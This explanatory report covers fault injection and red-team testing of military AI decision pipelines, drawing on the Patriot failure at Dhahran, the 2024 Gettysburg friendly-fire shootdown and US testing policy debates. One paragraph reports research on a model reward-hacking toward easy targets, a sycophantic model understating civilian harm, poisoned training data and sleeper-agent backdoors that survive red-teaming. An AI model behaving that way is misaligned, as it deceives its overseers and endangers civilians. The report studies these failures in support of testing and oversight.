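# Fault injection and red-team testing of military AI decision systems

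## Military AI decision pipelines and how small faults become large failures

In a military AI decision pipeline, AI models turn sensor readings and stored data into an assessment of the situation and a recommendation, followed by a human decision and an action. Testers disturb the pipeline by corrupting a radar feed, delaying a message, cutting a data link or having colleagues play the enemy, then record whether the system detects the disturbance, contains it or passes it on. Any such deliberate change to a system's inputs, data, timing or internal messages is called a perturbation.

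Testers mainly look for nonlinear failure points, which are conditions under which a small further change causes a disproportionate loss of performance. A pipeline can perform well throughout a trial and still be close to such a point. Armed forces publish little about how their fielded systems perform in these tests, so much of the public evidence comes from aviation, driving and computer engineering.

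### From radar pulse to launch

The stages of Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles, are unusually well documented. Its radar first sends out pulses and receives echoes. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, calls an object's position at one moment, given by a single echo, a plot, and a series of plots a track. The computer uses the track to work out the object's speed, direction and altitude. To keep the track going, it predicts where the object will be next and processes only the echoes from a small region around that prediction, called the range gate. An object that appears inside the gate confirms the track.

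The system next identifies each target. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and the system combines the answer, or lack of one, with other evidence. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) lists six possible labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. The computer then ranks the targets by priority, which amounts to a recommendation.

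The crew's response to that recommendation depends on the mode. In semiautomatic mode, the operators select and engage targets. In automatic mode, the system does both while the operators mostly watch and can override it by hand. The 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft exposed the limits of this arrangement. In the last stage, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, the control computer sends a launch command by radio or optical fibre, steers the missile to the target's vicinity and maintains a two-way data link with it until the fuse arms.

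All of this has to happen fast. The Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 flew at about 3,750 miles per hour, or roughly 100 kilometres a minute.

Every stage contains at least one threshold, a score above which a system raises an alarm, accepts an identification or hands over to a person. The radar processor drops echoes too weak to stand out from noise. The range gate sets a threshold on position, so the computer uses an echo just inside the gate and ignores one just outside. Status lamps also have thresholds. In the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, the lamp for a data link glows green when the other end acknowledges at least 90 percent of messages, amber between 50 and 90 percent, and red below 50. The crew sees no change in the lamp when a link falls from 99 percent to 91, but a further drop of two points turns it amber.

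The Patriot of that period ran on conventional programs. AI models are now entering the middle stages of the pipeline, or buyers want them to. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, called for proposals for software that would fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified reports into a continuously updated picture of threats. The unit complained that existing tools have trouble separating objects that fly close together and keeping their models of the threat current, which are tracking and identification problems. The call is evidence of demand for such software, but not of what control shelters use today.

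AI tools are already in use at the recommendation stage. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe software whose AI agents merge intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. They point out that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not cover such tools because it presumes that a person still decides. They also raise the problem that the person chooses from a list the software has already compiled. Their example concerns ground targets, but the same problem applies to air defence. Corrupt or outdated data can then lead to a decision to use force even though every formal step of human approval took place.

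### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is wrong behaviour seen from outside. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the standard statement of this scheme. If a broken receiver stops a friendly jet's IFF reply from reaching a ship, the broken receiver is the fault, the label "unknown" on the jet's track is the error, and a missile fired at the jet is the failure.

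The chain from fault to failure can stop at several points, and usually does. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. An error can vanish because the program overwrites the bad value before anything uses it, or because a second source of the same information outvotes it. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system. A trial without failures is therefore equally consistent with a system that has no faults and with one full of latent errors that nothing has yet used.

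The scheme also applies at every connection between components in a pipeline, because one component's failure is an external fault for the component that depends on it. A tracker that loses an aircraft for ten seconds has failed, and the identification model downstream receives that gap as bad input. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where the tester draws the system boundary, and a test of the identification model alone will not show how its mistakes affect the ranking of targets.

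A system can do exactly what its specification requires and still behave unacceptably because the specification left something out. Avižienis and colleagues class this as a specification fault and note that people often recognise it only after it has caused damage. A test plan written from the same specification will tend to have the same omission.

### Injected faults and live opponents

Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults to see whether a system detects, contains or spreads them. Most are the kind that occur by accident, such as a frozen sensor, a clock that runs slow, or a message that arrives late or twice, and they do not react to what the system does. Testers can run an orderly campaign of injections because they choose the faults, can repeat them exactly, and can vary one at a time.

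A red team is a group that plays the adversary and attacks a system to find its weaknesses. When one attack fails, its members use what they learned to try another. An attack from outside normally needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the attack do harm, so much of a red team's work is looking for one.

Fault injection and red-team testing can use the same perturbation. False radar echoes might come from a faulty amplifier or from a jammer, and the bits that reach the computer could be identical. But the two practices choose perturbations differently, which changes what their results mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipeline copes with 99 of 100 equally likely disturbances. It fails about once in a hundred times when disturbances occur at random, but every time if an opponent has found the one that works and keeps using it. The failure rate from an injection campaign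 is therefore a poor guide to performance under attack. Similarly, Avižienis and colleagues thought that security evaluation lacked an accepted basis in probability where faults are intentional.

Red teaming has the opposite weakness. It can prove that a way in exists, but a failed attempt shows only that a particular team did not find one with the time and access it had, and that result is hard to quantify.

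### Drift, combination and feedback

A pipeline's loss of performance is not always proportional to the size of the disturbance, so testers cannot simply measure the loss from a small disturbance and scale it up. Proportionality fails in at least three ways, and each defeats a different kind of test.

In the simplest case, a quantity drifts across a threshold. A clock slips, a sensor slowly loses its calibration, or a link drops a few more messages each day. Nothing visible happens until the quantity crosses the threshold, and then the function stops. Short tests miss this because each one starts with the drift reset to zero. Avižienis and colleagues classify the build-up of rounding errors, like memory leaks, as "software aging", or damage that grows with running time.

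Two faults that are each tolerable alone can also combine to cause a failure. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea as the jet was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that Link 16, the data network that connects ships and jets, had suffered regular outages for weeks beforehand, and that the strike group had left repeated IFF malfunctions essentially unaddressed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch changed in the cruiser's combat information centre while the jets were on their way back. The new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction and saw the jets as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly.

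The accident had human as well as technical causes. The Navy's statement, which Janes quoted, attributed the misidentification to too little integrated training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. The missing handover note was also a fault in the decision pipeline, which includes people. The IFF fault had been survivable because the crew knew about it, and the missing note removed that protection. The ship could have passed a test of the IFF fault with a well-briefed crew and a separate test of the watch change with a working IFF system. Testing faults in pairs is the obvious answer, but it requires many more tests, since a hundred possible faults make 4,950 pairs.

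Feedback, which is harder to see in a diagram, occurs when the output of one stage returns as input to an earlier one. Suppose each cycle multiplies the error by *g*, so that after *n* cycles an initial error *e* becomes *e* × *g*ⁿ. In an invented example, an error of 1 percent shrinks over 20 cycles to about 0.12 percent if *g* is 0.9, and grows to about 6.7 percent if *g* is 1.1. The two systems look almost alike in any single cycle. The nonlinear failure point is at *g* = 1, and a modest change in load, noise or settings can push a pipeline past it.

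Trackers contain a feedback loop by design, since each detection determines where the next range gate goes. A false echo inside the gate can pull the estimate off the target, and the next gate moves with it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about a slower loop, in which operators hand more of their reasoning to the software as it improves and so lose the practice they would need to catch its mistakes. They offer this as a plausible mechanism, and it would be hard to measure in a trial lasting a few days. Tests on recorded data miss the tracker's loop, because the recorded echoes stay the same wherever the gate moves.

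### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

The best-documented case of drift in air defence is a Patriot battery's failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, when an Iraqi Scud struck a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, published that May, reported that 97 people were wounded and that no Patriots were fired. The software was conventional and contained no AI model, but a pipeline with learned components can fail in the same way.

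Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be, the computer converted that count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 runs on forever (0.000110011001100…), as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the stored value was too small by about one part in a million. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds, and after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the loss had reached 0.34 seconds.

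A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift from the centre of the target as running time increased. The first three columns below follow its table. The fourth is scaled in proportion from the 20 percent shift at 8 hours, the only shift that users in the field had reported as a percentage.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Range-gate shift (metres) | Shift as share of gate | Target inside gate? |
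|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | yes |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% | yes |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% | yes |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% | at the edge |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% | no |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% | no |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% | no |

The error grows by about 7 metres every hour, from the first hour to the hundredth, but tracking fails abruptly. Officials of the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. A shift of that size puts a target that starts in the middle of the gate at its edge. The figures imply a gate about 275 metres across, so this happens at around 20 hours. Between the nineteenth hour and the twenty-first, the gate moves only about 14 metres, but the battery goes from tracking the missile to searching the wrong place.

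These figures are calculated, and the real edge of the gate was probably less sharp, because a target away from the centre already had a lower chance of being tracked. GAO did not say how much lower. The table's distances also imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second, but the same report elsewhere gives a speed nearer 1,680. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far outside the gate.

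The rounding error alone does not explain the failure. A tracker needs the time between two radar pulses, and if both times come from the same slightly slow conversion, nearly all of the error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. Over one second, about a millionth of a second of error would remain, enough to misplace a Scud by two millimetres. Skeel explained the rest in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* in July 1992. While adapting the old code to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they inserted it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer could then subtract a truncated time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

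The Dhahran failure therefore came from mixing two ways of calculating time as well as from drift. The truncated constant did little harm while every calculation used it, and the more accurate routine would have done none if the programmers had used it throughout. Engineers repeat old tests after a repair because repairs can introduce new faults, but a short repeat test would have passed here because the discrepancy grows from zero each time the clock restarts.

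Patriot's designers had expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries stayed in one place and were left running. No one had challenged the assumption of short runs, and field data that might have done so were scarce. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders declined to attach external ones for fear of causing a shutdown. Israeli commanders did attach them, and on 11 February the Project Office received Israeli data that showed the 20 percent shift after 8 hours of continuous running.

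That gave the Army two weeks' warning and enough data for a simple calculation. If the range gate shifted 20 percent after 8 hours, it would shift 50 percent after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction but did not use the data to work out when the system would become ineffective. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. The corrected software was released on 16 February. On 21 February the Project Office told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how many hours that meant. Turning the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

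Alpha Battery, which was protecting the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, after delays in arranging wartime transport. A battery with a correctly placed gate might still have missed the missile, since Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all. The Army later ran an endurance test on the system to check that long running times caused no other trouble.

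## Three views on testing before fielding

People who disagree about how to test military AI can all cite Dhahran. An endurance run of a day or two before the war would have exposed the drifting range gate, so perhaps a force should find a system's failure modes before relying on it. Yet the fault was found because Israeli batteries were in use and recording data, and the corrected software arrived a day late, so perhaps it is better to field systems early and update them fast. A third view is that the Army used its evidence badly, because nobody stopped relying on Patriot's good record once crews ran it for far longer than its designers had planned.

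These readings match three positions in the current argument, referred to here as test-first, learn-in-use and narrow-claims. Hardly anyone holds one of them in pure form, and official documents often mix two.

### Test first

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue for testing first, even though the Pentagon is trying to move quickly. They think many of the barriers it has removed were overdue for removal, but they worry that it cannot yet evaluate a system before deploying it. Its older AI tools did one task and stayed fixed, so one round of tests could serve for years, whereas a generative model does many tasks and keeps changing. Reliability also varies greatly from task to task. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and invented details about nonexistent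 things up to 94 percent of the time. HalluLens dates from April 2025, so those rates describe models well behind today's, and recalling facts is a different task from ranking targets. The width of the range matters more to the argument than its level, because a buyer who has not measured a model cannot know which end it is near.

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that a force that skips evaluation to gain speed may lose that speed because its operators trust the tool too much or too little. A fluent recommendation with precise coordinates encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Unexplained failures reduce trust, and operators who stop trusting a tool work around it. Kane and Chaudhry give no case of operators abandoning a tool for this reason, and the heavy use of AI in the 2026 Iran campaign suggests that too much trust is the more immediate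 danger.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways list failure modes that researchers have produced in experiments with leading models. An enemy might corrupt the training data. A model rewarded for confirmed targets might learn to prefer easy, low-value ones, and a sycophantic model might understate its estimate of civilian harm when the true figure would complicate a mission. They want the Pentagon to fund more testing now, before a team that Congress set up finishes a standard assessment framework, and to stress-test decision-support software on realistic simulated ranges. Their list also includes "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. These are a problem for the test-first view because research suggests that such behaviour can survive red-team testing, so testers could miss it.

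For weapons, US policy is already largely test-first. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. The policy dates from November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) gives January 2023 as its latest update. Whatever route a weapon takes through procurement, the directive's third section requires the following:

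- realistic developmental tests and operational tests, the latter with typical users under conditions close to those of real use;
- evidence that the weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts, with an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior";
- confirmation that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data;
- after the first operational test, further tests of software changes to check that they have not degraded critical safety features, and tailored tests of new operating states as the test office directs;
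- monitoring in service, to spot changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing.

The directive's standard throughout is "sufficient confidence", which it does not define numerically. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The directive covers software that identifies, cues or prioritises targets when it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but not when it stands alone, which leaves a gap in its coverage of decision pipelines. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close the gap by treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

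A second gap is in senior review. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attack by missiles and other materiel are exempt. Patriot's automatic mode, used against ballistic missiles, fits that description. Such systems must still be tested, but no senior panel has to judge whether the tests were adequate. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can also waive the review for other weapons, though the waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements.

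Some of this may since have changed, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell on 3 September. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Pentagon a week after the order to ask how it would limit the risks of a revision that compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the Pentagon discloses little about which weapons go through review. Outsiders would therefore struggle to check whether it had limited those risks. A department official told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The 2023 text has a looser requirement, for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

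### Learn in use

The official case for speed is in the AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's other name for the Defense Department, which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. Hegseth treats military AI as a race in which waiting also does harm, and holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its users intend. According to the strategy, commercial models are continually becoming more robust. If that is right, a force that keeps an older, well-tested model also gives up some safety.

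The department aims to have a company's model in service within 30 days of its release, a target that Hegseth made a primary criterion for future purchases. Operators try the model in continuous field experiments, report back within days, and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Managers judge success by speed of deployment, usage and effect on missions. The appeal is obvious to anyone who has run a military trial, because no test range reproduces an opponent who is trying to win. But the method requires someone to record what happens, which American Patriot commanders declined to do in 1991.

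Hegseth's strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate. It sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than statute, so the board could apparently waive the testing duties that the directive's own waiver clause does not cover. A Senate bill that NOTUS described in June would put some of the directive's safeguards into law, where the board could not waive them. These include duties to report incidents and to share details of safety testing with Congress.

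The 2026 campaign against Iran is the main operational evidence for this view. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say this was more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Pentagon data, there were 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. NOTUS reports 1,000 attacks in the first day rather than 1,000 targets, a different measure because a listed target has not necessarily been struck.

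A force that had insisted on completing every evaluation first might not have had this capacity. But the figures count targets and don't show how many were correct. One early strike hit a girls' school, reportedly because of outdated data. The tempo doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets, either. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but several reviewers working in parallel could spend longer than that on each. If each review took ten minutes, a figure chosen only for illustration, the work would take 167 hours, or seven people working round the clock. The published totals don't include the number of reviewers or the time spent on each target.

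The trade between delay and undiscovered faults can be put in numbers, all of them invented. Suppose the existing method makes 5 errors in every 100 decisions, a new AI system makes 3, and a headquarters takes 1,000 decisions a month. Three months of testing then costs 60 errors that the new system would have avoided. Let *p* be the chance that the new system hides a fault that would cause a burst of 300 errors before anyone stopped it, and *d* the chance that testing finds that fault. Testing pays when

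*p* × *d* × 300 > 60, that is, when *p* × *d* > 0.2.

If *p* is 0.5, testing is worth the wait when it has a 60 percent chance of finding the fault, but not when it has a 30 percent chance. If operators could stop the burst after 30 errors instead of 300, no test would be worth a three-month wait, because even a test certain to find a fault that was certain to exist would prevent only 30 errors. This calculation treats all errors as equal, which a commander would not, but it explains why so much of the dispute is about how well testers search and how fast people intervene.

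*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president issued in June, calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also makes assurance one of four pillars of policy and requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of the AI that national security agencies adopt, so it is not simply a second instalment of the January strategy, as is often assumed. Companies may not materially alter a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which makes a model less likely to change after testing without the testers' knowledge.

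Kane and Chaudhry read the memorandum as mandating deployment of new models within a month, but the 30-day target is in the January strategy, not the memorandum's public text. They also complain that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. That is broadly fair, though the memorandum does assign some of the work. It gave the director of national intelligence and the secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. A plan due within 90 days was to include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

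### Narrow claims and evidence that expires

Supporters of the narrow-claims view doubt that either more testing or more use will justify confidence in an AI system as a whole. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) starts from the assurance case, which safety engineers use to justify trust in a system. An assurance case consists of a claim about what must hold, evidence from tests, and an argument for why that evidence supports a claim about the system in the field. For example, the claim might be that a pipeline identifies aircraft correctly over the Red Sea, and the evidence might be two hundred successful trials off California. Engineers would then have to argue that air traffic, radio conditions and crews in the two places are similar enough for the result to carry over.

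Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that this connecting argument is the weak point for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools and memory. They find that the record does not support broad claims about such a system, but that it could support narrower ones, such as a claim limited to a bounded set of missions, if the methods mature. Where nobody can produce evidence, they want someone to be responsible for the remaining doubt, and they want the existing evidence to expire under set conditions. For Patriot, this might have meant a certificate valid for eight hours of continuous running, with a named officer responsible for renewing it. At Dhahran, that certificate would have lapsed days before the Scud arrived.

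If test results expire when a model is replaced, frequent updates can leave operators without current results. Suppose a new model is released every *R* days and enters service 30 days later, and a full evaluation takes *T* days from release. For any *T* between 30 and 30 + *R*, each model has finished results for a fraction 1 − (*T* − 30)/*R* of its time in service. With invented values of 90 days between models and 60 days of testing, operators lack finished results for a third of the time. If testing takes 120 days, each model leaves service on the day its evaluation finishes. Testers could avoid this by reusing evidence from one model to the next, but that requires the kind of argument that Richard and colleagues find weak.

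CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar position in a policy brief on the hope that AI will give commanders "decision advantage", the ability to decide faster and better than an opponent. Its analysts argue that nobody can guarantee that a probabilistic system will behave as intended, and that attempts to make AI more robust tend to reduce its performance elsewhere. They mainly fear escalation, in which bad information from a faulty or compromised system pushes leaders in a crisis towards war. They would limit AI to narrow questions that suit it, leave people to interpret an adversary's intentions, and consider excluding AI from some areas altogether. They also want the senior officials who will rely on a system to help test it.

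The older theory behind this comes from *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. Perrow looked for two properties. Interactive complexity lets small failures combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. Tight coupling makes steps follow one another too quickly and rigidly for anyone to intervene. A fast pipeline with feedback between its stages has both. On this theory, backup devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow proposed redesigning such systems, restricting them or, for the most dangerous, giving them up. The theory is a weak guide to testing because it offers no measure of how much complexity or coupling is too much. It is also hard to refute, since any accident appears to confirm it and even a decade without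 one is little evidence against it.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, would restrict AI's roles according to terrain. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts all pointed to enemy fighters in one place. Ramos authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped, but would leave the decision to fire in close ground combat to people. Ramos thinks autonomous engagement may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude, open ocean and structured airspace.

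The episode is odd evidence for human judgement, since a human judged wrongly. The argument also assumes that the sky is simpler than it is. Patriot lost track of the Scud in open air, and the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet over the sea. Restrictions based on terrain would have permitted both systems, whereas restrictions based on tested conditions, such as hours of running or a working IFF system, would have caught the problem in each case. Restrictions must also hold up under the pressure of war. Patriot itself was built mainly for one kind of target and adapted to another. Directive 3000.09 already obliges commanders to use weapons in keeping with their testing and approval.

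### Who is there to do the testing

All three positions assume a supply of competent testers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reported 378 AI use cases across the Pentagon as of February. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads on their safe and responsible use, though the services and agencies carry out most of the work. GAO found that the office has trouble with staffing and coordination, and recommended that it define the roles in its forum for resolving problems and how often the forum meets. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that three of ten authorised posts for overseeing responsible use were filled in February. An earlier recommendation that the department set a timeline for defining its AI workforce was still open in September 2025, when GAO noted that it had received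 no further information.

Directive 3000.09 gives the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation a separate and large role. The office oversees standards for realistic operational tests, approves test plans for major weapons, and judges whether they have met the standard. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous strength. Demand for evaluation has meanwhile grown. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of leading AI models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, with no matching growth in its capacity to evaluate them.

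Since August 2025, the Chief Digital and AI Office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. That under secretary also oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons and set up the Barrier Removal Board. So one official supervises testing, the responsible use of AI, and the removal of obstacles to speed and fielding. This arrangement could settle disputes quickly, but it leaves fewer people who can object.

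### British and NATO policy

Allied policy differs from American policy mostly in how it describes the human role. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight", from the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 of November 2024. Wider British doctrine uses the phrase "meaningful human control". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgement and care together with clear human responsibility. The wording matters to testers because a trial can check for control by measuring whether a person can stop a system before it fires, while there is more room to argue about what would count as failing a requirement for "appropriate judgment".

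JSP 936 covers AI across defence, so it applies to a stand-alone targeting tool even though the tool is not a weapon. NATO's position on testing itself is close to the Pentagon's. The NATO principles call for testing and assurance within defined use cases throughout a system's life, and leave certification to existing NATO and national procedures.

### Common ground and open questions

The three views partly overlap. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which Directive 3000.09 incorporates, limit testing to "explicit, well-defined uses", which is close to a narrow-claims position. The directive also states that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets, so US policy has never required zero risk from testers. Hegseth's strategy includes a project to speed up simulation. Kane and Chaudhry regard "test now, deploy forever" as obsolete, and Richard and colleagues accept that some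 evidence can come only from systems in service. The remaining dispute is over how much must be known before fielding, which depends on six questions.

Learn-in-use works only if a pipeline can contain its faults, so that early mistakes stay small enough to learn from without serious harm. Perrow's theory predicts that mistakes in a complex, tightly coupled system often will not stay small.

The test-first view depends more heavily on whether testers can find the conditions where performance collapses. If they can do so reliably, a few months' delay helps a great deal. If the worst conditions are rare combinations, or triggers that an enemy has hidden, the delay helps less, and restricting the system's role looks better by comparison.

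Test results may not carry over from the laboratory to the field, or from separate parts to the assembled pipeline. Those who favour making only narrow claims from tests doubt that results carry over in either case. Test-first programmes need them to do so at least partly in both, since no force can try every combination of weather, enemy and crew before a system enters service.

The other two arise once a system is running. Test results may show that an alarm goes off too rarely or that a confidence score is too high, but changing a threshold to fix one problem can cause another, and engineers who change it often may be fitting it to the last fault they saw. If every earlier safeguard fails, someone has to notice, decide and act before the first irreversible consequence. Official policy in Washington, London and Brussels relies on that person, but how often he or she would have enough time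 needs to be measured.

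## Injecting faults into sensors, data and decision steps

Engineers use fault injection to measure how well a pipeline stops faults from spreading. They developed the method on equipment such as railway signalling and fault-tolerant computer networks, where the usual concern was a broken chip. In a military pipeline, an out-of-date database entry can do as much damage, so the tests have to include data faults as well.

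### How a campaign works

*Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990) proposed injecting physical faults into a prototype to test the mechanisms meant to tolerate them. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) described a fault-injection campaign as four sets: the faults, the system's activity while a fault is present, the readouts testers collect, and the measures they compute. Each experiment combines one fault with one stretch of activity, and a campaign may include thousands of experiments.

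Testers first choose which faults to inject. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes a typical set-up in which an injector draws the type, location and time of each fault from a library. Arlat and colleagues recommended randomly sampling both faults and system activity from those expected in service, because a hand-picked list biases the estimate.

The workload matters as much as the fault, because it determines which faults stay dormant. When researchers ran Ferrari, a University of Texas injection tool, on Sun workstations, many faults in system libraries and input-output routines went undetected because programs seldom called those routines. Ftape, a University of Illinois tool, can inject faults into whichever component is busiest. An air defence system tracking two airliners may never activate a fault that a raid of forty missiles would expose at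 once.

Triggering the injection with a timer is simple but makes the effects hard to predict. An injection triggered by an event is easier to repeat. The event might be a read from a particular memory address or, in a decision pipeline, a change in a track's label from unknown to hostile.

Testers then record whether the fault produced an error, whether the system detected the error, and whether it still delivered correct service. Arlat and colleagues set aside runs in which the fault never produced an error, because those runs provide no evidence about detection. They separately counted errors that the system seemed to tolerate without detecting them. Some of those errors had probably disappeared, but others may have stayed hidden, so a cautious analyst counts them all as potential failures. Recording can also distort the result. Hsueh and colleagues warn that added software may disturb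 the workload, and in a pipeline a logging routine that delays each message by a few milliseconds changes the timing under test.

Arlat and colleagues applied the method to Delta-4, a European project to build a fault-tolerant computer network. Their test network had four computers, each with a controller that was meant to disconnect its computer from the network if the controller failed. The team forced false electrical levels onto the pins of 86 chips in one controller and monitored the other three computers. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, and 93 percent of the injected faults produced errors.

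In an early version of the system, the network tolerated 85 percent of those errors. In the other 15 percent, at least one healthy computer dropped out, and in 3.45 percent all three did, so a fault in one part disabled the whole network. The experiments helped the team debug the communication software, which raised the share of tolerated errors to 90 percent. A redesigned controller with duplicated circuits that checked each other then raised it to 99.55 percent, with 18 failures in 4,019 experiments. Partial tests of the newest software on the old controller showed no significant gain, so most of the last improvement came from the hardware.

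The testbed reset itself after every experiment, which kept runs comparable but would have hidden an error that builds up over time, like the clock drift in the Patriot battery at Dhahran. A fault-injection campaign for a military system therefore needs some runs that last for days.

### Faults for each stage

The Delta-4 tests injected only electrical faults. To test a decision pipeline, testers have to inject faults at every stage and decide in advance what would count as containing each one.

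| Stage | Faults to inject | What would count as containment |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A radar feed drops out, reads 200 metres too far, or arrives two seconds late | The tracker marks the track as uncertain or relies on another sensor |
| Stored data | A record is stale, duplicated or mislabelled | The software compares it with newer evidence and holds the target for review |
| Model computation | A bit flips in a stored weight, or an old version of the model loads | A range check, version check or second copy rejects the output |
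| Messages | A message is lost, repeated or out of order | The receiver notices the gap in numbering and asks again |
| Recommendation | A wrong target appears in the operator's list | The operator rejects it before it takes effect |

The size of a fault can be a poor predictor of the size of the error it causes. Suppose a model stores each weight as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, and one weight is 0.5. Flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which a simple range check would catch. Flipping the lowest bit of the exponent turns it into 1, a plausible weight that would pass the same check.

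Data faults also range from obvious to subtle. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories. The obvious faults it lists include text in the wrong encoding and numbers where the software expects words, which tend to stop a service. Drift is harder to notice. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from those the model learned on. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but their meaning has changed, as when a type of lorry that used to carry launchers starts carrying food. Existing tools can generate sudden or gradual drift, but testers still have to decide which changes are realistic for a given theatre.

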